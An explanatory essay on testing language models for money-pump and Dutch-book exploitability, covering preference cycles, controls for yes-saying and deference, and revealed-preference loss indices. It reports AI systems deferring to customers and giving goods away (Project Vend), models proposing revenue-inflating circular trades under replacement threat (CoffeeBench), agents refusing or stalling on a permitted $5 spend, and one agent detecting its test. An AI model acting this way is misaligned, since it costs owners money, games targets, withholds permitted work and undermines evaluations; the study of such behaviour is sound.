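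A program outside the model could correct for cyclic preferences by collecting the model's choices, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them, and using that ranking for every trade. If the model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 55%, the program would ignore the weakest preference, C over A, and rank A above C. This would protect the account even if the model's answers stayed cyclic, but only for items the program had already ranked.

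No known 2026 study has run a money pump on a language model with offers it could refuse, although one may exist. We therefore don't yet know how much a model would lose across separate conversations, or how much of that loss a ledger would prevent.

### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text guarantees that they can be pumped, so no experiment is needed to show it. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then either outputs the most likely word, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Neither method resembles comparing the value of each action and choosing the best.

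The argument assumes that the model is semantically coherent, meaning that its probabilities for answers to related questions are consistent with each other. Suppose the model treats four preference orderings as possible answers to questions about A, B and C.

| Ordering, best to worst | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 20% | no | yes | yes |
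| C, A, B | 20% | yes | no | yes |
| C, B, A | 20% | no | no | yes |
| Total for yes | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If a model has a 60% chance of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, greedy selection will make it choose that way every time, so an exploiter could collect a fee at every step. If the model samples its answers instead, it will accept each step only 60% of the time, and will accept 40% of the steps in the opposite direction. The cycle is then less reliable, but the model can lose money in both directions.

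Goldstein constructs a Dutch book in a similar way. The model names a price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if a statement is true. Statements A and B can't both be true, and the model is unsure which of three sets of prices is right.

| Probability | Price for A | Price for B | Price for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| 30% | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 30% | $20 | $10 | $30 |

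Greedy selection gives $30 for A and $40 for B. It also gives $30 for "A or B", because the last two rows both have that price and their combined probability is 60%. An exploiter who sells the model the first two tickets and buys the third from it makes $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the rows and give prices of $21, $25 and $46, which are coherent.

These examples show that a next-word predictor can be exploitable, but not that it must be. Suppose a model gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1, and chooses between any two in proportion to their weights. It chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. These probabilities are semantically coherent in Goldstein's sense, because they match a mixture of all six possible orderings, with the most likely ordering at 38%. Yet greedy selection always follows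 the ranking A, B, C, so no cycle appears.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when a model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), its random choice follows exactly this kind of rule, which economists call the conditional logit model. Under greedy selection, the model has no cycles as long as each option keeps the same weight whatever the alternative. That isn't guaranteed, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model has cycles.

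The argument is stronger when the model samples its answers at random, because any agent whose answers vary may pay for a swap and later pay to reverse it. But it also assumes that the model gives the same mixture of answers when a swap carries a small fee as when it is asked only which option it prefers. A model could give mixed answers about whether it prefers A to B and still refuse almost every offer that carries a fee.

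Recent models often give very steady answers, although Goldstein expects them to remain uncertain because their training text contains many points of view and training penalises extreme predictions. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually chose decisively in each comparison, and GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts in the stock study were similarly steady. These models still gave conflicting answers to related questions, so their inconsistency seems to come less from uncertainty about each answer than from a failure of the semantic coherence that Goldstein assumes.

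A model can also reason before it answers. It could write out the three sets of prices and average them before naming a price, and its next word would then be nearly certain. Goldstein's comparison would no longer distinguish the model from a person who averages. The preference-reversal test suggests that models don't yet do this reliably, since more reasoning reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

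Goldstein accepts that the guarantee doesn't hold within a single conversation. A model that can see it chose A over B and B over C can then choose A over C, escaping the pump as a resolute chooser would.

Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from an AI system that had turned against them, and that short conversations might be safer because they keep a model exploitable. Such a pump would work only if the system kept no records and went on accepting offers from its opponents. An AI system capable of managing large resources could keep an external ledger, as the experimenter does. Keeping a model's memory short would also put its users at risk, since a fraudster could run the same pump on a model managing a customer's money.

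## Separating preference from acquiescence and deference

A language model can lose money in a pump without having a preference cycle, because companies train their assistants to be agreeable. Acquiescence is a tendency to accept an offer whatever it contains, and deference is a tendency to do what the other party seems to want. Training can also make a model so careful with money that it refuses good trades, which can hide a real cycle. To measure preferences, an experimenter therefore has to find out which trades the model accepts or refuses for other reasons.

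### How yes-saying inflates the result

Suppose a model accepts each of the three offers in a pump 80% of the time, so it completes the circuit in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of runs. If it also accepts each offer in the reversed cycle 70% of the time, it completes the reverse circuit in 34% of runs. Most of the apparent exploitation then comes from a general tendency to accept offers rather than from a preference cycle.

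The acceptance rates show roughly how often the model accepts offers automatically. Suppose it accepts a share a of offers automatically and judges the rest on their merits. At any one moment, it can't prefer C to A enough to pay for that swap and also prefer A to C enough to pay for the reverse. So among the offers it judges, its acceptance rates in the two directions add up to at most 1, even if its preferences fluctuate. Across all offers, the two rates add up to at most 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a. The actual total is 1.5, so a must be at least 50%. It can't exceed 70%, because the model refuses 30% of the reversed offers. If the model judged every offer on its merits, it would accept between 33% and 60% of the forward offers and complete between 4% and 22% of circuits.

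Caution can distort the result just as much. Another model might have a perfect preference cycle but refuse 60% of all offers simply because they involve money. It would accept 40% of the forward offers and none of the reversed ones, and would complete only 6% of circuits. The yes-saying model looks eight times as exploitable by that measure, although the cautious one has the stronger cycle.

### Changing the items on offer

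The reversed cycle can't distinguish acquiescence from fluctuating values, because both lead a model to pay in both directions. Offering to swap an item for an identical one, for a fee, can separate the two. Two identical mugs are worth the same however much the model's liking for mugs varies, so a model that pays $1 to exchange them is either saying yes automatically or not reading the offer. The prompt should state that both mugs are new and undamaged, since the model might otherwise assume the swap has some purpose.

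The experimenter can also offer a plainly worse item, such as a $5 voucher for the model's $10 voucher from the same shop. A model that will pay a few cents for nothing may still refuse to lose $5, so this control tests whether its agreeableness extends to larger losses. The opposite offer, a $10 voucher for the model's $5 one at no charge, tests for excessive caution. If the model refuses that trade, its refusals in the pump are weak evidence of its preferences.

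The table shows how four agents would respond to these offers if each had only one reason for its answers.

| Offer | Preference cycle | Fluctuating values | Acquiescence | Excessive caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward swap for a small fee | accepts | sometimes accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Reversed swap for a small fee | refuses | sometimes accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Identical item for a small fee | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
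| Plainly worse item | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| Plainly better item, free | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |

A deferential model and an acquiescent one would give the same answers if the user seemed to want every trade. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change who makes the offer.

### Yes-or-no questions and the order of options

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements say. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, do the same. He asked them to classify legal texts in English, German and Polish, either by choosing between two named options or by answering yes or no. For example, he might ask whether a model agrees that a sentence is a definition or, in another version, whether it disagrees.

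Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. They answered "no" to plain yes-or-no questions 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent option when the question was worded neutrally. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

His figures fit another explanation at least as well, which is that the models may lean against whatever statement the question contains. GPT-4o chose the first option in 63% of the neutral English questions, but gave the equivalent answer in only 37% of the plain yes-or-no versions, 42% of the "agree" versions and 43% of the "disagree" versions. The equivalent answer in the "disagree" version is "no", so a simple habit of saying "no" should have raised that last figure above 63%. Instead, all five models moved away from the first option under all three wordings. Part of the shift may also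 come from the neutral question, which always named the same option first. A model that favours the first option it reads would have chosen that option too often there.

On either reading, asking "Do you accept?" could make such models look harder to exploit than they are. To avoid this, experimenters can offer a choice between two named options, such as keeping the mug or paying 10 cents for the pen. Running some sessions with each format would show how much the yes-or-no question changes the acceptance rate.

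Named options create another problem, because some models choose by the order in which they see the options. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on choices between two products on a simulated shopping site. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 to 54 points less likely to do so.

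Balancing the order means offering every pair in both orders. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also measures the effect of a user's opinion only on questions that a model answers correctly in both orders. An experimenter could similarly measure the effect of a user's wishes only on pairs where the model picks the same item in both orders. That would exclude choices that depend on position, but also many weak preferences. The paper also found that repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more answers than giving it once, so the pump and its control should include the same number of requests.

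### Labels that move with the offer

An exploiter can influence an agent's choice without asking for anything. Cherep and colleagues added short messages to product pages, for example describing the product as a best seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. When two products had the same rating and price, the messages made GPT-4o 62 percentage points more likely to choose the product with the message. The effect was 56 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 53 for GPT-5 and zero for GPT-4.1 Nano.

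Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are much more susceptible than people, but this is less clear for the messages than for ratings. Their human participants took only the version in which ratings and prices could differ, and the messages had an effect of 9.9 points on them. In that version, the effect was larger than this for eight models and smaller for nine. Following a message can also be sensible when the products otherwise look the same, since an expert recommendation is some evidence of quality and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real benefit.

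Still, a model that always follows the label would be easy to pump in separate conversations. The exploiter labels C a best seller when the model holds A, then B when it holds C, then A when it holds B. The model pays for each swap, although it may have no preference between the unlabelled items. An experimenter could check for this by repeating the circuit without labels, or with the label on the item the model already holds. In the shopping tests, a statement that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated their effect, so a client's instructions can protect against this kind of influence.

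### Changing who makes the offer

Researchers usually call deference in language models sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the measurement of sycophancy to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Later tests measure how often a model changes its answer under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects, and separates this from cases where an objection leads the model to correct a mistake.

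A trading experiment could use a similar measure. After a refusal, the user asks the model to reconsider without giving a reason, and after an acceptance, the user asks whether it is sure. A model that changes its answer in both cases is following the user rather than favouring trade.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured smaller shifts. They gave 18 models prompts about 349 factual claims. Language models wrote the prompts in the voice of users who believed or doubted each claim to different degrees. The researchers excluded prompts that contained new evidence. Language models also estimated the belief expressed in each prompt and answer by judging what the speaker would consider a fair bet. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, multiplied by 100, with both in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). A score of 20 means the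 model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

Among the leading models in August 2026, deference scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. Every model deferred more when users assigned a task that assumed the claim was true. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the highest score among the leading models was 70. Telling a model to make a trade is closer to assigning a task than to discussing a claim, so a model that doesn't defer in conversation may still defer in a money pump.

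Deference of this size would allow a Dutch book if the model traded on the beliefs it expressed. Suppose a model with a score of 28 gives an event a 50% chance when talking to a neutral user. It would give about 65% to a user who sounded 90% sure and about 35% to one who sounded 10% sure. An exploiter could sound doubtful and buy a ticket from the model for $0.35 that pays $1 if the event happens, then sound confident in another session and sell it an identical ticket for $0.65.

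To measure deference in a pump, an experimenter can present the same offer as coming from the user in some sessions and from a stranger in others. A model that accepts 80% of the user's offers but only 40% of the stranger's is probably responding to who makes the offer. As with bets, the model might be suspicious of the stranger rather than deferential to the user, so a third group of sessions should use an automated marketplace with a notice that its offers are picked at random.

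### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. Employees talked the model into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% employee discount, given that 99% of customers were employees. The model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It seems to have deferred first to the critic and then to the customers who wanted discounts.

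Anthropic speculated that training the model running the shop to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. But the shop's total loss doesn't measure this deference, because the shop also lost money in other ways. The model priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched them. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, which an agreeable assistant would surely have accepted.

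Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and another AI agent acting as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Counting only discounts would therefore overstate the improvement. Employees had also grown tired of asking for deals, so some of the drop may reflect less pressure rather than more resistance. Anthropic found that requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the chief executive did.

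Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions in their newsroom, according to an account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. One reporter got the earlier version to stop charging for goods by citing an invented company rule, and that version lost more than $1,000. The later version resisted for a while, then made everything free after a reporter produced forged board meeting documents. Forged documents are false evidence, so giving in to them is partly gullibility. A test of deference alone should use requests that give the model no new reason to agree.

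Concessions like these would make a money pump possible, though none of these customers ran one. If a customer buys a $10 item at a 25% discount, returns it, and persuades the model to refund the full $10, the shop gets its item back but loses $2.50, even though the model has no preference cycle.

### Trading for a client

A model may be less generous when it is clear whose money it is spending. The shopkeeper's customers worked for the company that owned the shop, so it may have treated them as users to help rather than buyers to negotiate with. An experimenter can test this by telling the model in some sessions that it is trading for a client, who keeps whatever is left of a real budget, and that the person making the offers is not the client.

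Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that models can trade for clients without conceding everything to the other side. Claude agents represented 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, and bought and sold the employees' belongings. The agents negotiated without human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals near the middle of a scale from unfair to one side to unfair to the other.

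In parallel markets that didn't lead to real exchanges, Anthropic gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so clients may not notice when their agent gets them a worse price.

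In Anthropic's market experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for sellers' asking prices. Giving an agent that instruction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its deference. The market also wasn't designed to be adversarial, and agents represented both sides, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would resist a person trying to exploit them.

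### Refusing money and refusing circular trades

Models can also be too reluctant to transact. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave 11 AI agents the details of a prepaid card with $5 on it and told them to spend it however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled and three donated the money to charity. One agent advised the researchers to freeze the card because they had revealed its number, and another accused them of fraud. Claude Code found a draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that it was in an experiment.

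The paper was written for a humorous conference and reports only one trial of each setup, so seven out of 11 isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents refuse gifts. But the reasons the agents gave matter to anyone running a money pump, because a model that refuses to enter a card number may still be willing to make the trade. Keeping the money in an account that the model is clearly authorised to use would avoid this problem.

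A model may also refuse a circular trade because it looks improper. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models run farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee market. In one test, the researchers told two rival roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, running one of them, proposed that each sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, though the coffee and the payments would cancel out.

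| Model running the rival roaster | Runs with an inflated circular trade |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined trades that would have inflated two firms' revenue, because that revenue would have had no economic substance. The trades weren't a money pump, since they left neither firm poorer. The models that accepted weren't necessarily being deferential, because the trades helped them reach their own target. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn of an audit or prohibit fraud was enough to stop the trades. An experimenter should therefore also offer a circular series of trades with no fee. A model that refuses even those may be avoiding something that looks like fraud rather than protecting its money.

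The main *CoffeeBench* experiment, which had no such target, suggests that a model's readiness to give way also depends on its role. As a roaster, Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked, while other models offered 2–9% less, and it paid about $4 a kilogram when others paid $5 to $7. The farmers who lowered their prices also ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sugiura and colleagues point out that the farmers had only two roasters to sell to, so they may have given way because of their weak position. A money-pump experiment should therefore test the model as both a buyer and a seller.

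### Whether deference counts as exploitability

Deference is a confound in studies of rationality. Transitivity is a condition on preferences, and if a model would give an item away to anyone who asked, its willingness to pay to swap that item is not evidence of cyclic preferences. A money pump would also be an inefficient way to exploit such a model, since an exploiter could ask for everything it holds instead of collecting small fees.

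The owner of the money bears the loss whatever its cause, so the owner should care about the total amount that a persistent customer can extract. That total includes any money the model would also have lost on reversed or pointless trades, and an experimenter who subtracted those losses would understate the risk of using the model.

A deferential model may not be losing anything by its own standards if it wants to please people and is paying to do so. For such a model, "C, having pleased the customer" is a different outcome from "C", so it gets something for its fee. The argument about the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat is similar. The automated marketplace can test this, because accepting a randomly chosen offer there pleases nobody. If the model stops paying there, it may well have been paying for the customer's approval. But a shop owner who asked the model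 for profits would still be poorer, and didn't ask it to buy approval.

Going along with a request isn't always a mistake. If users ask a model to swap their own mug for a pen and pay the fee from their own account, the model is doing its job. Botas and colleagues deal with a similar problem by counting deference to instructions only when the user clearly needs an accurate answer. In a money-pump experiment, the money should belong to someone other than the person making the offers, and the model should know this.

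Deference and preference cycles also need different remedies. A program that ranks the items and makes every swap according to that ranking would stop a model from paying for swaps that lead back to the item it started with, but it wouldn't stop a model acting as a shopkeeper from giving discounts. A rule against giving in to customers could reduce losses just by making the model firmer, so smaller losses wouldn't show that its preferences had become more consistent.

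## Scoring the loss and comparing agents

Counting violations and measuring their cost can rank agents differently. Suppose one shopper makes ten inconsistent pairs of purchases, and an exploiter could take 1% of what she spent on each pair. Another shopper makes only one inconsistent pair, but an exploiter could take 30% of what he spent on it. The first shopper is less rational by count, but the second would lose a larger share of the money involved. There are also several ways to turn losses into a score, and these can disagree with each other too.

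### The money pump index

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an index for shopping records. Suppose a shopper buys 4 tins of beans and 1 of soup when beans cost $2 and soup costs $1. Later, beans cost $1 and soup costs $2, and she buys 1 tin of beans and 4 of soup. She pays $9 each time, although the other basket would have cost only $6. An exploiter who started with the first basket could sell it to her for $9 and buy the second for $6, then later sell her the second for $9 and buy back the first for $6, making a profit of $6. The index is this profit divided by the $18 she spent, or one third.

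For a longer cycle, let xᵢ be the i-th basket the shopper bought and pᵢ the prices at the time, so the basket cost pᵢ·xᵢ. The index is the sum of pᵢ·(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) divided by the sum of pᵢ·xᵢ, where the first basket follows the last. A cycle counts only if, at the prices of each purchase, the next basket cost no more than the one bought, and at least once cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids such cycles.

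An older index, by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how much of each budget one would have to treat as wasted before the violations disappear. The two indices can rank the same shoppers in opposite orders.

| | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase | paid $10, other basket $9.90 | paid $10, other basket $9 |
| Second purchase | paid $10, other basket $5 | paid $10, other basket $9 |
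| Waste by Afriat's method | 1% | 10% |
| Money pump index | 25.5% | 10% |

Afriat's method breaks the cycle at its weakest link, so it leaves out the $5 that the first shopper could have saved on her second purchase. In the shopping records that Echenique and colleagues studied, the correlation between the two measures was 0.78 for pairs of purchases but 0.52 for cycles of four.

Andrews points out a flaw in each. Suppose that on one of her two trips, the shopper with the tins could have bought the other basket for exactly $9. Her waste is zero by Afriat's method, because even the smallest cut in her budget would break the cycle, while the money pump index is 3/18, or 17%. If that basket had cost one cent more, she could not have afforded it, and the index would have been zero.

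### Supermarket records

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 broke the axiom at least once, but the index averaged only about 6%, or about $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Few households had a typical violation above 10%.

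Even that figure may sound larger than it is, because the index divides the loss only by spending on the baskets in the cycle. A household with a single inconsistent pair of months would lose about $26 of the roughly $5,500 it spent on food in two years, or less than half a percent.

Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the price data could account for the violations. Their data recorded shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of purchases, mostly because of coupons. When they assumed errors about as large as the coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. They acknowledge that their test leans towards this result, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before it rejected rationality in even 5% of cases. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether these shoppers were rational.

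They also report that older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had higher scores, but in their fullest analysis only the differences by income and household size are statistically clear.

### Adding up everything an exploiter could take

The money pump index scores one cycle at a time. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) instead calculates the most an exploiter could take from a whole purchase history. The exploiter sells the consumer every basket when she wants it, but buys the same baskets in whatever order is cheapest. The difference between her spending and his is the total money pump.

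This exploiter can also profit from consumers who obey the generalized axiom. Suppose a consumer buys 3 litres of milk when it costs $2 a litre and 1 litre when it costs $1, for $7 in total. Buying 1 litre at the high price and 3 at the low one would have cost $5, so the total money pump is $2. The money pump index is zero, because the $1 she spent at the low price wouldn't have bought 3 litres.

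Whether she made a mistake depends on what money was worth to her. A consumer with quasilinear utility maximises the value of what she buys minus what she pays, so every dollar matters equally to her. Suppose the two extra litres are worth $3 to her. She wasted $1 by paying $4 for them the first time, and missed a gain of $1 by not buying them for $2 the second time. If they are worth $3.50, she wasted 50 cents and missed a gain of $1.50. The total is $2 for any value between $2 and $4, and more for any other value. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in general, the total money pump equals the smallest amount of quasilinear utility that the consumer can have wasted, whatever her tastes.

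But if she bought more milk the first time because she had just been paid, a dollar was worth less to her then, and her choices may have been sensible. The total money pump therefore suits small, regular purchases better than decisions made with very different budgets. Echenique and colleagues made the same assumption about the value of a dollar when they tested whether price errors could explain the violations.

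The proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching suppliers to customers, such as bakeries to cafés, at the lowest total cost. Here the exploiter matches baskets to shopping dates, and a computer can find the best match quickly. By contrast, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed that averaging the money pump index over every cycle is impractical for large datasets. With 26 periods, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. The total from the best match also changes smoothly with prices. In the example where one cent removed a violation, it falls only from $3 to $2.99.

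Lanier and colleagues also consider the case where prices and purchases keep following the same random pattern. They show that an exploiter who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket comes up will eventually earn as much per period as one who foresees every purchase. The exploiter must hold stock, and the consumer must keep buying from him.

### What to divide the loss by

All these measures calculate how much could have been extracted from the households, since nobody actually sold them anything. When an experimenter carries out the trades, the loss is a sum of money, but comparing agents still requires a denominator, for example when two agents each receive 50 offers and finish with the item they started with.

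| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $200 | $100 |
| Completed circuits | 10 | 2 |
| Total loss | $10 | $8 |
| Loss per offer | **$0.20** | $0.16 |
| Loss per completed circuit | $1.00 | **$4.00** |
| Share of starting money lost | 5% | **8%** |

The bold figures mark the agent that looks more exploitable. Loss per offer best measures what an exploiter earns for his effort. Loss per completed circuit measures how much the agent pays when the pump works, but it leaves out how often the pump fails, so an agent that refuses 99 offers out of 100 can have the worst score. The share of wealth lost matters most to the owner of the money, but it is meaningful only if the starting sum is realistic, since an imaginary million dollars would make almost any loss look trivial.

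The fee can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent accepts 90% of swaps at a 10-cent fee and 5% at a $1 fee, while another accepts 30% and 25%. At 10 cents, the exploiter earns an average of 9 cents per offer from the first agent and 3 cents from the second. At $1, he earns 5 cents and 25 cents. An experimenter who tests only one fee could report either agent as safer, so it is better to test several fees and publish the average loss per offer at each.

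### Average losses, worst losses and learning

Averaging over cycles can lower a household's score when it commits another violation. A household with one violation of 10% scores 10%, but a second violation of 2% lowers its average to 6%, although an exploiter now has more opportunities. The maximum doesn't have this problem, and Smeulders and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum and minimum, which are easy to compute. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* reports both for the 396 supermarket households that broke the axiom. Across these households, the smallest violation averaged 3.4% and the largest 9.4%, and the worst single cycle reached 40%.

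The average is the agent's expected loss to an exploiter who picks a cycle at random, while the maximum is its loss to one who knows its weaknesses. In an executed pump, the maximum also depends on the number of runs, because a hundred runs will usually include a larger loss than ten. Comparing two agents' worst cases therefore requires the same number of runs for each.

If agents learn, the comparison also depends on how long the experiment runs. An agent that loses $3 on its first circuit and then stops trading has lost more after four circuits than one that loses 50 cents on every circuit, but less after ten. Reporting the loss for each circuit separately shows this difference. People became more consistent after losing money in an enforced pump, but practice without losses may help less. In *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* (Hammond and Traub, 2012), students made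 investment choices over 16 rounds and learned their payoff only at the end. They showed no clear tendency to choose fewer plainly inferior options in later rounds.

### Scoring zero without being coherent

The easiest way to avoid every pump is to refuse every trade. To detect this, the experimenter should mix in plainly good trades that carry a small fee, such as 10 cents to swap a $5 voucher for a $10 one, because an agent that rejects anything with a price attached might still accept a free upgrade. With 20 of these trades, an agent that refuses everything loses nothing to the pump but misses $98 in gains. An agent that accepts all 20 and loses $3 to the pump still gains $95 for its owner. The experimenter should set a minimum acceptance rate for the good trades in advance and treat a zero loss from any agent below that rate as uninformative.

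Another agent might follow a fixed rule that has nothing to do with the goods. An agent that always picks the first option loses nothing if every offer lists "keep what you have" first, but pays for every swap if the experimenter reverses the order. An agent that always takes the item whose name comes first in the alphabet will never trade in a circle, but it will reverse its choice between a mug and a pen if the experimenter renames them "cup" and "biro". Changing the order, the names and the other items on the menu exposes rules like these.

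Menus can affect more capable choosers too. The 12 language models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* ranked investments consistently and rejected options that were clearly worse. But changing an option's position in the menu, or adding a third option that nobody should choose, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Such a shift changes the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent, so tests that vary the menu need to include close decisions as well as easy ones.

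An agent can also score zero because the exploiter missed its cycles. Suppose 1% of item triads would produce a cycle. An exploiter who tests 50 random triads has about a 60% chance of finding none, while one who tests 300 has about a 5% chance. A report of zero losses should therefore state how many items, triads, wordings and fees the exploiter tried. The experimenter can also run the same search on a simulated agent with a known cycle. If the search misses that cycle, its failure to find one in a real agent is weak evidence that none exists.

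Searching for longer cycles doesn't always reveal many more inconsistent households. When Echenique and colleagues extended their search from pairs of purchases to cycles of up to four, the number of possible cycles rose from 325 to 95,225, but they found only one more household that broke the axiom.

Some tests can hardly detect inconsistency. If a shopper has twice as much to spend in one week as in another, at the same prices, and spends the whole budget both weeks, no choices can break the axiom. Even in the supermarket data, when Echenique and colleagues replaced the real purchases with random ones, only three or four of the 494 households broke it, compared with 396 when the purchases were real. The simulation randomly chose how much money to spend on each product, so the simulated shoppers tended to buy less of whatever became more expensive, as a sensible shopper would.

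Hammond and Traub made their test harder to pass by adapting it to each person. Their students divided tokens between two accounts, one of which would be chosen at random to pay out. The options in the third stage of each round depended on what the student had chosen in the first two. Both earlier choices were available again, and each used up the whole budget. A consistent student would pick one of them or a combination between them. A student who picked anything outside that range would be choosing a combination they had already passed over when it was cheaper.

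Hammond and Traub classified students as rational if they were consistent significantly more often than chance would predict. Of the 39 students who reached the third stage, 19 passed, compared with 5.2% of simulated random choosers. Reinhard Sippel's earlier experiment tolerated choices that wasted up to 10% of the budget, and 91.7% of people and 98.5% of random choosers passed. Few random choosers passed the newer test partly because Hammond and Traub set the threshold so that no more than about 10% would. But the students passed far more often than that, so the test did separate people from random choosers.

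Andrews suggests a similar approach for language models, where a second model would propose new choice problems based on the first one's earlier answers. He notes that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on Afriat's index in a 2023 study, better than people in comparable experiments, but that the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Problems with more goods and budgets might reveal more inconsistencies.

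### Comparing weaker and stronger models

Suppose an exploiter searches 200 triads for a cycle in a weaker model, finds one, and then offers the same trades to a stronger model. The stronger model will probably lose less, even if it has just as many cycles, because the exploiter chose the items to fit the weaker model's mistakes. A fairer comparison lets the exploiter search each model separately with the same number of questions, then tests each model with new offers. Offering both models the same trades is still useful for testing whether a weakness carries over, but it doesn't show which model is more exploitable.

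If a language model plays the exploiter, it should be the same one in both searches. Otherwise, a larger loss may reflect a better exploiter.

Agents also need to be compared on the same problems. Andrews and Sarkar found that the average arbitrage profit was almost four times as high for questions about stock returns on a day two years ahead as for questions about the next day. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, the incoherence score for one forecasting method, kernel ridge regression, ranged from 0.008 to 0.12 across datasets, although the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. Scores from experiments that use different problems therefore can't be compared directly, even if they are calculated with the same formula.

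The models should also receive the same role, instructions, starting money, fees and record of past trades. Reasoning settings are especially important because more reasoning alone can make a model more consistent. An experimenter can compare models at equal cost or at each one's best setting, but should say which. Andrews and Sarkar gave their 15 models identical prompts but left each at its provider's default reasoning setting. They note that asking the questions differently might change the ranking.

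The way an experimenter records answers can create a difference between agents. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* used internal scores for models with public weights but repeated choices for the others, so a gap between the two groups could partly reflect the method. Asking again after a refusal can also skew the comparison. Andrews and Sarkar did this when a model refused to give a forecast, which is reasonable in a survey, but in a money pump an agent that refuses often would receive more offers than one that accepts at once.

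Finally, the experiment needs enough trades to tell the models apart. If a weaker model completes 10 circuits in 100 attempts and a stronger one completes 5, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in five even if the two were equally exploitable. With 100 and 50 circuits in 1,000 attempts each, the gap would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The experimenter would still need to run the control paths and the plainly good trades on both models, because the stronger one might complete fewer circuits only because it accepts fewer trades overall.
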